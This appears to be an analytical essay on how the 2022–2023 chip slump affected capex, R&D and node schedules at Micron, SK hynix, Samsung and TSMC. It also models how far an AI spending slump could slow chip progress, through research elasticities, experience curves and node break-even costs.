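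World chip sales fell only 8.2% in 2023, according to SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year*. Memory did much worse than logic because one company's standard memory chips can usually replace another's, so a glut pushes down everyone's prices. In iTnews Asia's *SK Hynix says chip industry woes "unprecedented"*, an analyst said that memory makers had lost their bargaining power to customers with full warehouses. In the quarter to early December 2022, Micron's DRAM revenue fell 41% from the previous quarter because it sold about 25% less DRAM at prices more than 20% lower. A foundry makes each chip to order for one customer, so it loses orders in a slump but has no stock of standard chips to sell off cheaply.

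Memory makers also can't save much by producing less. Micron's revenue halved in the year to August 2023, but its cost of sales stayed at about $17 billion. Excluding write-downs of unsold chips, it fell only about 5%.

| Company and period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, year to August 2023 | $15.5 billion (−49%) | Net loss of $5.8 billion | $7.0 billion (−41%) |
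| SK hynix, 2023 | ₩32.8 trillion (−27%) | Operating loss of ₩7.7 trillion | Planned cut of more than 50% |
| Samsung, 2023 | ₩259 trillion for the whole company (−14%) | Operating loss of ₩14.9 trillion on chips | ₩48.4 trillion on chips (+1%) |
| TSMC, 2023 | Down 8.7% in dollars | Profit | $30.5 billion (−16%) |

The Micron figures come from Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023), and SK hynix (2024) reported its revenue and loss. The US news channel NECN reported that Samsung's loss on chips was a record.

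### What the memory makers cut and what they kept

In October 2022, SK hynix announced that it would cut investment by more than half the next year and make fewer of its less profitable products (SK hynix, 2022). According to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Turns to Loss for the First Time in 10 Years*, the company had invested about 19 trillion won in 2022, and it kept spending on HBM3, then the newest high-bandwidth memory, and on the latest ordinary memory for servers and phones.

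Micron cut its capex plan twice in three months, from $12 billion in fiscal 2022 to about $8 billion and then to between $7 billion and $7.5 billion. Spending on chipmaking machines fell by more than half, though Micron kept buying the EUV machines it needed to develop its next DRAM generation. Spending on buildings rose because Micron expected to need new fabs later in the decade. It also started about 20% fewer wafers, and by June 2023 the cut had grown to nearly 30%.

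Micron's R&D spending fell during fiscal 2023, although the annual total of $3.11 billion was almost the same as the year before. In the last quarter Micron spent $719 million on R&D, 14% less than a year earlier, while revenue fell 40%. R&D therefore fell about 0.36% for each 1% fall in revenue, a larger response than Intel's in 2001 or ASML's in 2009. Part of the saving came from lower pay and suspended bonuses, which Micron expected to reverse, but it also planned to shrink its workforce by about 10%.

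The company paid for this partly with debt. Its operations brought in $1.6 billion of cash in fiscal 2023, down from $15.2 billion the year before, and it borrowed $6.7 billion. Its total debt roughly doubled, to $13.3 billion. A memory maker can borrow at this rate for a year or two if lenders expect a recovery, but probably not for five years.

Samsung, the largest memory maker, refused to cut its investment. It described the slump as a chance to prepare for the future, much as Intel did in 2001 (Asia News Network, *Samsung defies chip price slump, vows to continue investment*, 2023). Its chip capex was 47.9 trillion won in 2022 (Samsung, 2023) and 48.4 trillion in 2023, including spending on new HBM capacity (Samsung, 2024).

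Samsung trailed SK hynix in HBM despite spending more. SK hynix was Nvidia's only supplier of HBM3, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix swings to profit; sees 60% surge in HBM demand*, and its HBM3 sales grew more than fivefold in 2023. By the last quarter of 2024, HBM made up over 40% of its DRAM revenue, TechPowerUp reports. Samsung's R&D and factory investment reached records that year, but its HBM business fell short of expectations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Impact of Memory Slump... Samsung Electronics Q4 Semiconductor Operating Profit*. The comparison suggests that a firm's total capex is a poor guide to how quickly it will produce the next important product, since most capex pays for capacity and HBM was still a small part of the memory business. It doesn't show that cutting investment is harmless, because SK hynix had a head start.

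### What arrived on schedule

| Technology | Published schedule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3E, an improved version of N3 | Second half of 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2023 |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Micron 1-gamma DRAM | 2024, changed to 2025 in December 2022 | Early 2025 |
| Micron HBM3E | Early 2024 | February 2024 |
| SK hynix HBM3E | First half of 2024 | March 2024 |
| Samsung HBM3E | Ready for mass production by mid-2024 | HBM sales below expectations in 2024 |

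In its annual report for 2022, TSMC scheduled N3E for the second half of 2023 and N2 for 2025, and it met both dates. According to its report for 2025, N2 entered volume production that year "as planned". TSMC published the 2022 report after the slump had begun, but it had already announced the 2025 date for N2 by June 2022. It had therefore planned the three years between N3 and N2 before it cut its capex.

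But the target was the whole of 2025, so N2 could have slipped by two or three quarters within the year and still met it. The public record therefore rules out a delay of a year or more, but not a shorter one.

The dates for HBM3E, a faster version of HBM3, are weaker evidence because the companies published them during the downturn, when they already knew how much they were cutting. In Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023), Mehrotra promised mass production in early 2024 of a product that Micron then called HBM3 and later sold as HBM3E. Daum's *Samsung's semiconductor slump sees it post worst profit in 15 years* reports that Samsung set its target even later, in January 2024. These dates show that two of the three companies could carry out a plan made in a slump, but not whether HBM3E would have come earlier without the slump.

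Micron's 1-gamma DRAM is the clearest case of weak demand delaying a node. *Micron to Bring EUV to Japan* (Shilov, 2023) reports that Micron had planned this generation, its first to use EUV machines, for 2024 but moved it to 2025 because of the PC slump and its own spending cuts. Micron said that it had lowered its forecast of long-term demand growth, and that introducing new nodes more slowly would keep supply in line with demand and raise the return on its R&D and capex. It also postponed its next generation of NAND flash memory.

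The previous generation, 1-beta, arrived on time in late 2022, but Micron held back its production. A memory maker has reason to hold back a new DRAM node during a glut, because the node puts more bits on each wafer and so adds to the oversupply. TSMC has less of this problem because its customers order a particular chip on a particular node, and many want the new node for its speed and lower power use.

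Micron expected the slower pace to be "an industrywide phenomenon". If Micron is right that all three large memory makers tend to slow down together, none of them loses many customers by waiting. Competition kept Intel from delaying its nodes in 2001, but it is less likely to prevent delays in a market where all three sellers want less supply.

The delay probably did little harm to price-performance. Micron was shipping 1-gamma chips in early 2025, with over 30% more bits per wafer than 1-beta for a comparable product. Memory that would have moved to the new node during the year of delay was instead made on wafers with about 23% fewer bits. A new node makes up only a small share of output in its first year, so the effect on average costs was much smaller. The delay also didn't hold up HBM3E, which Micron built on 1-beta.

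### TSMC's capex and the later shortage of AI chips

TSMC's capital spending fell 16% in 2023, from $36.3 billion to $30.5 billion, according to the market research firm TrendForce. It fell slightly again in 2024, to about $30 billion. But its R&D spending rose from $5.5 billion in 2022 to about $6.4 billion (NT$204 billion) in 2024.

TSMC cut capex because it didn't expect to need much more capacity. It had expanded quickly in 2021 and 2022, and its phone and PC customers were using up their stocks of chips. It didn't lack money. At the end of 2023 it held NT$1.47 trillion (about $48 billion) in cash, according to AllMind's *TSM Q4 2023 Earnings Call*, enough for more than a year and a half of capex.

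In *TSMC Risk*, published in his newsletter Stratechery in January 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that this restraint caused the later shortage of AI chips. He points out that TSMC's capex fell in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the large cloud companies were sharply raising theirs. Because fabs take so long to build, the ones TSMC didn't start in 2023 and 2024 could have supplied AI companies from 2025 to 2027.

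By early 2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all told investors that they couldn't get enough computing capacity. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, said that cloud companies had secured their power supply years in advance and had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. TechSpot reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more chips, and that Wei estimated demand for the most advanced chips at about three times what TSMC could make.

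Thompson is right about the timing, but the fall in TSMC's capex explains only a small part of a threefold gap. TSMC would have invested about 20% more over 2023 and 2024 if it had kept spending $36.3 billion a year, and about 80% more if it had raised capex by 30% in each of those years. Neither increase would have tripled its output. The real gap was probably smaller than threefold, because customers who fear a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. AI chips also need HBM, which was scarce partly because the memory makers had limited their capex too. In January 2024, SK hynix was still promising to keep any increase in capex to a minimum, and Samsung's chip capex in 2025 was 47.5 trillion won, slightly below its 2022 level, according to Samsung's *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026).

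So TSMC would have had to predict the AI boom to avoid the shortage, and not reacting to the slump wouldn't have been enough. Thompson similarly thinks that TSMC "didn't buy the hype", and he considers its caution rational.

Wei gave his reasons in January 2026, when TSMC planned capex of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year. He said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing carelessly would be a "big disaster" for the company. He had spent three or four months questioning his customers and their customers. The new spending would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, so he had to predict demand for 2028 and 2029.

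Misjudging demand is riskier for a foundry than for most companies. If TSMC spends $20 billion on a fab and spreads the cost over five years, the fab costs $4 billion a year whether or not anyone orders chips from it, and the empty capacity lets every customer bargain for lower prices. If TSMC builds too little, it loses some sales, but AI companies lose much more, because each chip they can't buy would have supported more revenue for them than for TSMC. Thompson concludes that TSMC passes the risk of underbuilding on to its customers, and that only serious competition from Samsung or Intel would make it build more. But TSMC raised its 2026 budget a few months later, so strong enough demand can also overcome some of its caution.

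The capex cuts of 2023 and 2024 reduced the number of chips TSMC could make two or three years later but had no visible effect on when N3E and N2 arrived.

### How much of this applies to an AI slump

AI demand was surging during this downturn. By June 2023 Micron was reporting very strong demand for HBM because of generative AI, while still cutting its forecasts for PCs, phones and ordinary servers. Those weak markets are the ones the industry would have to rely on if AI spending collapsed.

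HBM3E arrived on time because customers wanted HBM and memory makers kept investing in it, so its arrival is poor evidence of what would happen in an AI slump. In an AI slump, HBM would be the product with too much capacity, and NAND in 2023 is a better guide. SK hynix concentrated on cutting NAND investment and costs, and Micron delayed its next NAND generation. If memory makers did the same with HBM, memory bandwidth would grow more slowly, and it is already one of the slower-improving features of an accelerator.

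AI orders also probably shortened the slump. SK hynix returned to profit in the last quarter of 2023 after four quarters of losses, and Daum's *SK hynix swings to profit, remains cautious on facilities investment* attributes the recovery to demand for advanced memory, including HBM. Without AI orders, the memory makers might have cut research more deeply.

TSMC's rising R&D budget has the same problem. The company's revenue fell by less than a tenth, and for only one year, and its managers could already see AI orders growing. Its behavior in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if revenue fell by a third and its most promising market had just collapsed. The N2 date is somewhat better evidence, since TSMC set it before the AI boom and intended the node for phones as well as AI.

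A capex cut in 2027 would reduce supply mainly from 2029 on, regardless of which customers had stopped buying. If AI demand had recovered by then, buyers would face another shortage.

The speed of the memory makers' cuts is also a guide to what would happen if AI spending fell. Micron made its first cut in September 2022 and SK hynix announced its own in October, both before ChatGPT was released. Chipmakers' cuts were large relative to the fall in revenue, but uneven. For each 1% fall in revenue, Micron's capex fell about 0.8% and TSMC's fell almost 2%, while Samsung's chip capex didn't fall at all.

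Equipment makers did better than in earlier slumps because of Chinese demand unrelated to AI. World sales of chipmaking machines slipped only slightly in 2023, to $106.3 billion, according to SEMI, the industry's trade association. Sales fell 27% in Taiwan and 7% in Korea but rose 29% in China, to $36.6 billion. If sales to China had stayed flat, the world total would have fallen about 9%. China's drive to replace foreign technology would continue in an AI slump, but its chipmakers have already bought a great deal of equipment, and tighter export controls could stop them from buying more.

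Micron's decision to delay 1-gamma also holds up against the objection, and it is the most worrying evidence from this downturn. Micron made the decision in December 2022, before AI orders had changed its forecasts, and kept the 2025 date after they did. It had lowered its forecast for long-term growth in DRAM demand only slightly, from the mid-to-high teens to the mid-teens in percent per year. It had cut its NAND forecast from about 28% to the low-to-mid 20s. If such small changes helped postpone two memory generations, a collapse in AI demand could postpone them for longer, even at a company that could still afford the research.

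## How much slower chips improve when research spending falls

The effect of a slump on chip technology depends on how much research spending falls when revenue falls, and on how much progress slows when research spending falls. In past downturns, R&D fell about 0.12% for each 1% fall in revenue at Intel in 2001, 0.2% at ASML in 2009 and 0.36% at Micron in 2023. Economists have also measured how R&D responds to revenue in thousands of other firms. It is much harder to measure how progress responds to research spending, because the chip industry has never cut research deeply for long.

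### How closely research follows sales

One theory, often associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, implies that R&D should rise in recessions. Innovation takes people and equipment away from making and selling current products, and a firm loses less by doing this when customers are buying little.

Research spending usually falls in recessions. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, tracked the growth of US industry's R&D spending and of its scientists and engineers from 1954 to 2002. At least one of the two dropped in almost every recession year, with the early 1980s as the exception. *On the Cyclicality of R&D*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, also found that R&D rose and fell with output in 20 US manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1998.

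A lack of cash can't fully explain this. Companies with at least 5,000 employees did 81% of the R&D that US industry paid for and performed between 1957 and 1998, and such companies can usually borrow. In Barlevy's sample, R&D growth at public companies with at least $50 million in cash, roughly the richest third, dipped even more in recessions than it did at other firms.

He suggests that firms time their research so that new products arrive in a boom, because rivals soon copy or improve on an innovation and it earns most of its profit early. This reasoning fits Nvidia fairly well, because each of its chips has only a year or two before a better one replaces it. It fits TSMC less well, because a node takes five to seven years to develop, and demand at the start of the research is a poor guide to demand when the node goes on sale.

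In *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation*, Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014) used data on US public companies between 1975 and 2002 to estimate that R&D fell, on average, about 0.16% for each 1% fall in the output of a company's industry. The response was stronger in industries where products quickly become obsolete, which would include chips.

These results depended partly on a mistake in the data. Van Ophem, van Giersbergen and colleagues (2018) found in *The cyclicality of R&D investment revisited* that Fabrizio and Tsolmon had entered zero wherever a company's R&D figure was missing, which produced zeros in 38% of the observations. A company that reported its R&D one year and not the next therefore appeared to have cut it to zero. Leaving out the missing figures reduced the average response from 0.16% to 0.09%, and the extra response in fast-changing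 industries was no longer statistically significant in the full model.

However, 0.09% probably understates the effect of a slump. The calculation holds each company's cash flow, assets and debt constant, but a slump affects research partly by reducing cash flow. When van Ophem and colleagues left out these controls and used Barlevy's statistical method, they got 0.26% and 0.36%. The estimates in Barlevy (2007), *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, range from 0.21% to 0.92%, depending on which industries he included and how he measured output. At the top of that range, research would shrink almost in proportion to sales.

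Firms that can't borrow cut research more. *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2008) covers 12,966 French firms between 1993 and 2004, half of them with about 30 employees or fewer. French banks must report any firm that fails to pay a supplier, and firms with such a report received less new credit the following year. The researchers used these reports to identify firms that probably had trouble borrowing.

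Aghion and colleagues found that in firms with no missed payment, a 10% drop in sales raised R&D's share of total investment by about 0.2 percentage points, from an average of 5%. In firms that had missed a payment, the share fell by about 0.25 points. The firms with no missed payment also cut R&D, but its share rose because they cut investment in buildings and machines much more. The same drop in sales reduced their R&D investment by about 0.1% of their accumulated R&D, and their physical investment by about 1.3% of their physical capital.

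AI chip start-ups resemble the French firms that couldn't borrow, and a memory maker could too after several years of losses. Nvidia and TSMC have far more cash than they need for research, but Nvidia's purchase commitments could use up much of its cash in a deep slump.

Research also follows the business cycle less closely than factory building does in US data since 1950. *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles* (Crouzet and Eberly, 2026) reports that the correlation with the cycle is between 0.26 and 0.45 for R&D, depending on the data, and between 0.68 and 0.78 for equipment and buildings. These figures measure how regularly spending moves with the cycle, not how far, so they can't replace the elasticities above. The paper explains the difference by what a company can learn by waiting. A company that is unsure about demand can postpone a factory and learn more in the meantime, but it has to do the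 research to find out whether a new kind of transistor works. Uncertainty therefore discourages building but can encourage research. TSMC's plans fit this pattern, since Wei made the schedule for new Arizona fabs depend on the market but set a fixed date for A14.

Most of this evidence is consistent with R&D falling by 0.1% to 0.4% for each 1% fall in revenue. R&D could fall by more per 1% in an AI slump, because a severe one could halve Nvidia's revenue, while output fell by only a few percent in most of the recessions in these studies.

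Nvidia's research spending has also followed its revenue closely during the boom. In the year to July 2026, its revenue rose 106% and its R&D rose 65%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.7. If R&D responded the same way to falling revenue, halving revenue would cut it by 38%, compared with only 13% at an elasticity of 0.2. The 0.7 figure is probably too pessimistic for a short slump, because companies don't like to lose engineers they will soon need again, but it is more plausible for a slump that lasts many years.

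### Eighteen times the research for the same progress

The best-known evidence on how research affects chip progress comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They divide the growth rate of a technology by the amount of research behind it:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ research effort

For chips, the growth rate is how fast transistor density rises. Density doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, which is 35% a year with continuous compounding, or 41% from one year to the next. Research effort is the number of researchers that R&D spending could hire at the wages of highly skilled workers. By the 2010s, doubling density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year.

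Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in other fields. Research productivity fell about 5% a year for crop yields, and about as fast for treatments of cancer and heart disease. Growth often stayed fairly steady in these fields too, because rising research effort made up for the decline. The researchers suggest that research productivity may have fallen so quickly in chips because the industry expanded its research so much.

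Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. Chips are now tens of millions of times as dense as in the early 1970s, so each doubling adds vastly more transistors than it did then. It isn't surprising that this takes more researchers, and one could equally say that each researcher now achieves far more. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it makes little difference to a buyer of AI chips, who cares about next year's percentage improvement.

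The following equation describes the relationship between research and progress:

g = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of the technology, S is research spending and A is the current level of technology. The constant a sets the scale. The research elasticity λ determines how much faster progress gets when research spending increases. If λ is 1, doubling research spending doubles the growth rate. λ may be below 1 because research teams duplicate each other's work, or because companies fund their best projects first. The exponent β determines how quickly progress gets harder as the technology advances.

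When growth is steady, the increase in research must exactly offset the increase in difficulty. If research grows at rate gS and technology grows at rate g0, this means:

λ × gS = β × g0

An 18-fold increase in research over about 43 years is 6.7% a year. Density grew 35% a year, so β must be 0.19λ (6.7/35 times λ). If λ is 1, each doubling of density makes further progress about 12% slower for the same amount of research.

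We can't estimate λ and β separately from a history of steady growth. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.19 fits the data, but so does a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.077. With the first pair, extra research achieves more than with the second, but difficulty also rises faster. Their predictions differ only when research departs from its usual growth, as it would in a slump.

### If research spending stops growing

Todd predicted that hardware gains would fall to "near zero" if spending on chips leveled off. In the equation, a plateau in research means that S is constant. Difficulty still rises because the technology is still improving, so the growth rate falls at a speed that depends on the growth rate itself:

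dg/dt = −β × g²

The solution is:

g(t) = g0 ÷ (1 + β × g0 × t)

Growth has halved when β × g0 × t equals 1. Since β × g0 equals λ × gS, halving takes 1/(λ × gS) years. Research had been growing 6.7% a year, so halving takes about 15 years if λ is 1 and about 37 years if λ is 0.4.

The growth rate also falls more slowly over time, because the remaining problems get harder more gradually when progress is slower. Falling to a tenth of the original growth rate takes nine times as long as falling to half, or about 134 years even if λ is 1. Todd is right that progress slows if research stays constant, but the slowdown would take decades.

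For growth to fall by nine tenths within five years, λ × gS would have to be 1.8. If λ is 1, the industry would have had to multiply its research about sixfold every year to keep up its earlier pace, and chip research has never grown at close to that rate.

A milder version of Todd's argument is more plausible. Nvidia's research budget grew 65% in a year. If the recent pace of chip improvement required research to grow that fast, and λ were 1, the rate of progress would halve within two years of a plateau. But price-performance has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and research budgets grew much more slowly for most of that time, so most of the recent increase doesn't seem to have been needed to maintain that pace.

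More seriously, density no longer grows 35% a year. TSMC's reported and promised gains between N3 and A14 amount to about 6% a year. If density growth fell from 35% in 2014 to 6% in 2025 while research kept growing 6.7% a year, β has to be between about 1.3 and 2, far higher than in the steady decades. If research then stayed at its 2025 level, density growth would fall from 6% to 3% a year in about 8 to 12 years.

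λ matters less in this version, because a slowdown despite growing research is direct evidence that difficulty is rising quickly. If λ is 1, the same numbers also imply that density growth would keep falling toward 3% or 4% a year even if research spending kept growing, so a plateau in spending would bring forward a slowdown that was already under way.

This calculation is rough because it compares the whole industry's old trend with one company's recent nodes. It also applies only to density. Chip design and area per dollar have their own research and their own limits, so overall price-performance could slow more or less than density.

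### If companies cut research

In the equation, a cut in research spending lowers the growth rate immediately. If spending halves, the growth rate is multiplied by 0.5^λ, so it falls by 50% if λ is 1, by 24% if λ is 0.4, and by 9% if λ is 0.14, the default value in a model discussed below. The table also combines this effect with how R&D responds to revenue.

| Research elasticity (λ) | Years for growth to halve on a plateau | Fall in growth if research halves | Fall in growth if revenue halves, R&D elasticity 0.2 | Fall in growth if revenue halves, R&D elasticity 0.7 |
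|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 50% | 13% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 37 | 24% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.14 | 107 | 9% | 2% | 7% |

With mid-range values for how productive research is and how much companies cut it when revenue falls, halving revenue slows progress by about 5% to 18%. A technology that would have improved 30% in a year improves about 24% to 28% instead. The slowdown is severe only if research is very productive and companies also cut research spending almost in proportion to revenue.

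The last two columns would apply only if revenue halved across the whole industry. Phone and PC customers would keep buying if AI spending fell, and no single company does most of the research. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) estimates that the world was spending about $100 billion a year on hardware R&D at the start of 2025. This rough estimate starts from Intel's $17.5 billion in 2022 and assumes about a hundred firms, with the second spending half as much as Intel, the third a third as much, and so on. Nvidia now spends about $28 billion a year on R&D. If it cut that by 38%, the world total would fall by about a tenth.

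The equation also has no delay between research and results. In practice, a cut in 2027 would affect chip designs around 2029 or 2030, and process nodes in the early 2030s. If companies restored their budgets after two years, they might make up some of the lost work before the cut's effects appeared.

The effect also depends on which projects companies cut. Intel dropped unfinished networking products in 2001 and kept its manufacturing research, so the cuts did little damage to its process nodes. A company under pressure from shareholders might instead cancel work that won't produce results for ten years. Progress would then continue normally through the slump and slow long after it.

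The smooth curve also assumes that chips would still improve if research spending were halved. But a manufacturing node has large fixed costs, so a budget below a certain size could stop progress altogether.

### Where the low estimate comes from

The value of 0.14 comes from *GATE*, a model that simulates how AI development and the world economy affect each other. *GATE* applies the equation above to price-performance, measured as operations per year per dollar of hardware, and starts with growth of 27.5% a year. Users can change λ, but many will probably use the default.

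The first of the default's two parts is 0.4, an estimate of how progress responds to the number of researchers. The modelers took it from work by Erdil and colleagues on Stockfish, a chess program, because Stockfish had by far the best data. They write that they "anchor weakly" to this estimate and use it for both software and hardware. So this part of the default for chip research rests on evidence from chess programming, where researchers need no factories and can test an idea within days.

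The second part, 0.35, is the elasticity between research money and research labor. The model's documentation gives no source for it. An elasticity below 1 makes sense if companies compete for a limited number of engineers, because some of any extra money then goes to higher pay. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.35 gives 0.14.

That adjustment may be wrong for a slump. Companies usually find it easier to cut staff than salaries, so a 1% smaller budget could mean almost 1% fewer researchers, in which case 0.4 is the better number. Some companies do both, as in 2023, when Micron cut pay and planned job cuts. Values of λ in the model range from 0.0625 to 1, so halving research could slow progress by anywhere from 4% to 50%.

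The model's defaults are also inconsistent. The modelers cite an estimate, based on GPU data from 2006 to 2022, that each doubling of research yields about 5.2 doublings of price-performance. The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply the same ratio for density (35/6.7 ≈ 5.2). In the equation, this ratio is λ/β. The modelers set their equivalent of β to 0.4/5.2, or 0.077, which gives the cited ratio only if λ is 0.4. But they use 0.14 for λ, so the model's ratio is 1.8.

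This makes *GATE* predict a faster slowdown during a plateau than its own evidence supports. Growth would take about 47 years to halve with the default values, but about 135 years with a β consistent with the cited ratio. Neither figure includes the model's separate limit on hardware efficiency, set at 100,000 times the starting level. Each tenfold improvement toward that limit lowers the growth rate by a fifth of its original value, whatever happens to research spending.

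λ could still be 0.14, but that value is closer to a placeholder than a measurement. A value of 0.4 has slightly better support, and 1 is useful as a pessimistic case.

### Experience curves

Chips might also improve because companies make more of them. Engineers who run a process find the causes of defects, adjust the machines and waste less silicon. An experience curve has the form:

unit cost = c × X^(−w)

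X is cumulative production, c is a constant, and w sets the speed of learning. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of X, w is 0.32.

Suppose yearly output grows at rate q for a long time and then levels off. Cumulative production also grows at rate q until then, and t years later its growth rate has fallen to q/(1 + q × t). This is the research result with q in place of λ × gS. The rate at which costs fall halves 1/q years after output levels off.

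If output stops growing, how quickly cost reductions slow depends heavily on which production counts as relevant experience. If it is accelerator production, and output had been growing 50% a year, the rate of cost reduction would halve in about two and a half years. If it is all silicon wafer processing, and output had been growing 5% a year, this would take about 20 years. Halving output would be worse than a plateau because it would immediately halve the rate of learning.

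Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured experience curves for seven generations of DRAM made between 1974 and 1992. Cost fell an average of about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip as from a rival making one more. But little of this learning carried over from one generation of DRAM to the next.

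If the same is true of processors, a node's costs would fall more slowly after launch in a slump, because TSMC would process fewer wafers and find fewer defects. Buyers would then get less chip area per dollar than they would have without the slump. Lower production of the current node would do little to delay the next one, because most of the learning for that node would come after its own launch.

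Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared several formulas for predicting costs, using data on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to data from each technology's early years and checked its forecasts against the later years. The experience curve did best, but a formula in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year did almost as well.

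The two formulas gave similar forecasts because production of most of the technologies had grown exponentially. When output grows at a constant rate, time and experience increase together, so we can't separate their effects using past data. The formulas would give very different forecasts if production plateaued, so the success of experience curves in growing industries is weak evidence about a shrinking one. Some of the relationship between experience and price also exists because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

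### The boom as a test in reverse

The time between TSMC's full nodes has grown during the AI boom, which suggests that chip progress doesn't respond quickly to spending.

| TSMC node | Start of volume production | Years since previous node |
|---|---|---|
| N7 | Second quarter of 2018 | – |
| N5 | Second quarter of 2020 | 2 |
| N3 | Fourth quarter of 2022 | 2.5 |
| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 3 |
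| A14 | 2028 (planned) | 2.25 to 3 |

Density gains have also shrunk since N3. Meanwhile, TSMC's R&D spending rose from $5.5 billion in 2022 to about $8 billion in 2025, or 13% a year. That is about twice the long-run growth rate of the research effort behind Moore's law, though adjusting for engineers' pay would lower it somewhat.

This is good evidence that extra money can't speed up a node at short notice, but weaker evidence about the long run. TSMC had set the date for N2 before the boom and began work on A14 before the boom or around its start, so the first nodes that research done during the boom could shape from the beginning will arrive in the early 2030s. By the same reasoning, if those nodes are late, the cause may be a cut in research spending that nobody noticed at the time.

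Nvidia began releasing new chips more often. It introduced the V100 in 2017, the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the first Blackwell chips in 2024, followed by the improved B300 in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026. The faster pace is consistent with the shorter lead times of chip design.

More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, however. The B300's peak FP16 speed is about the same as that of its predecessor, the B200. The B300 improved 4-bit arithmetic and memory, which helps many buyers but is less than a full generation's improvement. If chipmakers released chips less often during a slump, they could combine two small upgrades into one larger one and lose little progress over several years.

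Nvidia's budget growth also allows a rough check on λ. Nvidia spent $5.3 billion on R&D in 2022, according to the figures behind *GATE*, and now spends more than five times as much. If λ were 1 for chip design, the rate of price-performance growth from design should have risen several-fold, even allowing for rising difficulty. It should have roughly doubled if λ were 0.4, and risen by about a quarter if λ were 0.14.

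Price-performance grew 30% to 40% a year over the long run and 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, though changes in margins and in the mix of chips affected the recent figure. These rates look much more consistent with a low λ than with a λ of 1. But this is only a rough check, because much of the new money went into networking and software, which FLOP/s per dollar doesn't measure, and some is paying for chips that Nvidia hasn't released yet.

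Nvidia's faster schedule also relied on research that TSMC had already done. Vera Rubin uses TSMC's N3 generation, which entered production more than three years before Vera Rubin did, so Nvidia can still move to N2 and A14.

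## Whether a smaller market could pay for the next manufacturing generation

With a research elasticity, progress slows gradually as spending falls, but a partly funded manufacturing node yields nothing, because a process that is 80% finished can't make chips. TSMC has to develop the process, build a fab and fill it with machines before it sells any wafers. It builds a node that it expects to earn slightly more than it costs, but if the expected market shrinks until the node would earn slightly less, TSMC may delay or cancel it, and transistor density then misses a whole step.

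### What a node costs

The consultancy IBS estimates that a fab processing 50,000 wafers a month at 2 nm costs about $28 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. That is $8 billion more than a 3 nm fab of the same size, mainly because the 2 nm fab needs more EUV machines. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* puts a new fab at about $30 billion. Both estimates come from consultancies, which sell advice to companies that face these costs and so have some interest in high estimates.

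TSMC's own plans suggest a slightly lower figure. In July 2026 it announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, and Wei said the money would probably pay for four or more fabs. That is at most $25 billion each, though the total includes packaging plants, which are cheaper. TSMC also has a reason to announce large sums in the US, where it receives government support.

TSMC doesn't publish the cost of developing a node. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) estimated that developing a new generation cost about as much as building a fab for it, which was then $7 billion. TSMC now spends about $8 billion a year on R&D and introduces a new node every three years, so developing a node costs at most about $24 billion. The true cost is lower because the R&D budget also covers packaging and improvements to older processes.

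Chip designers have their own fixed costs. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports an IBS estimate for a large 2 nm chip, which includes $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. The estimate assumes the company starts from nothing, but most designers reuse earlier work. Even at the full $725 million, design costs about $7 per chip for a phone company that sells 100 million chips, and $725 per chip for a company that sells a million accelerators, which is affordable when each sells for over $30,000. But a start-up that sells 10,000 chips would pay $72,500 per chip, so only companies with large sales can afford the newest node.

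TSMC also keeps its wafer prices private, and the published figures are mostly rumors from suppliers and customers, who may be bargaining at the time. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* lists $10,000 for an N7 wafer, $18,000 to $20,000 for N3, $30,000 for N2 and $45,000 for A16, an upcoming process related to N2. TrendForce relays a higher estimate for N3, $25,000 to $27,000, which would make N2 only 10% to 20% more expensive than N3.

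N2 is just over 15% denser than N3. If its wafers cost 15% more, each transistor costs about the same as before, and if they cost 50% more, each transistor costs about 30% more. On either estimate, transistors don't get cheaper, so customers move to N2 for speed and lower power use.

### The break-even volume

A node pays for itself if:

wafers sold × margin per wafer > development cost + fab cost

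The margin is the price of a wafer minus the cost of the materials, labor and electricity that go into it. Depreciation is not subtracted, because the cost of the fab is already on the right-hand side. In 2025, TSMC's production costs excluding depreciation were about 22% of revenue, which would leave $23,400 on a $30,000 wafer. A margin of $20,000 allows for some price cuts as the node ages.

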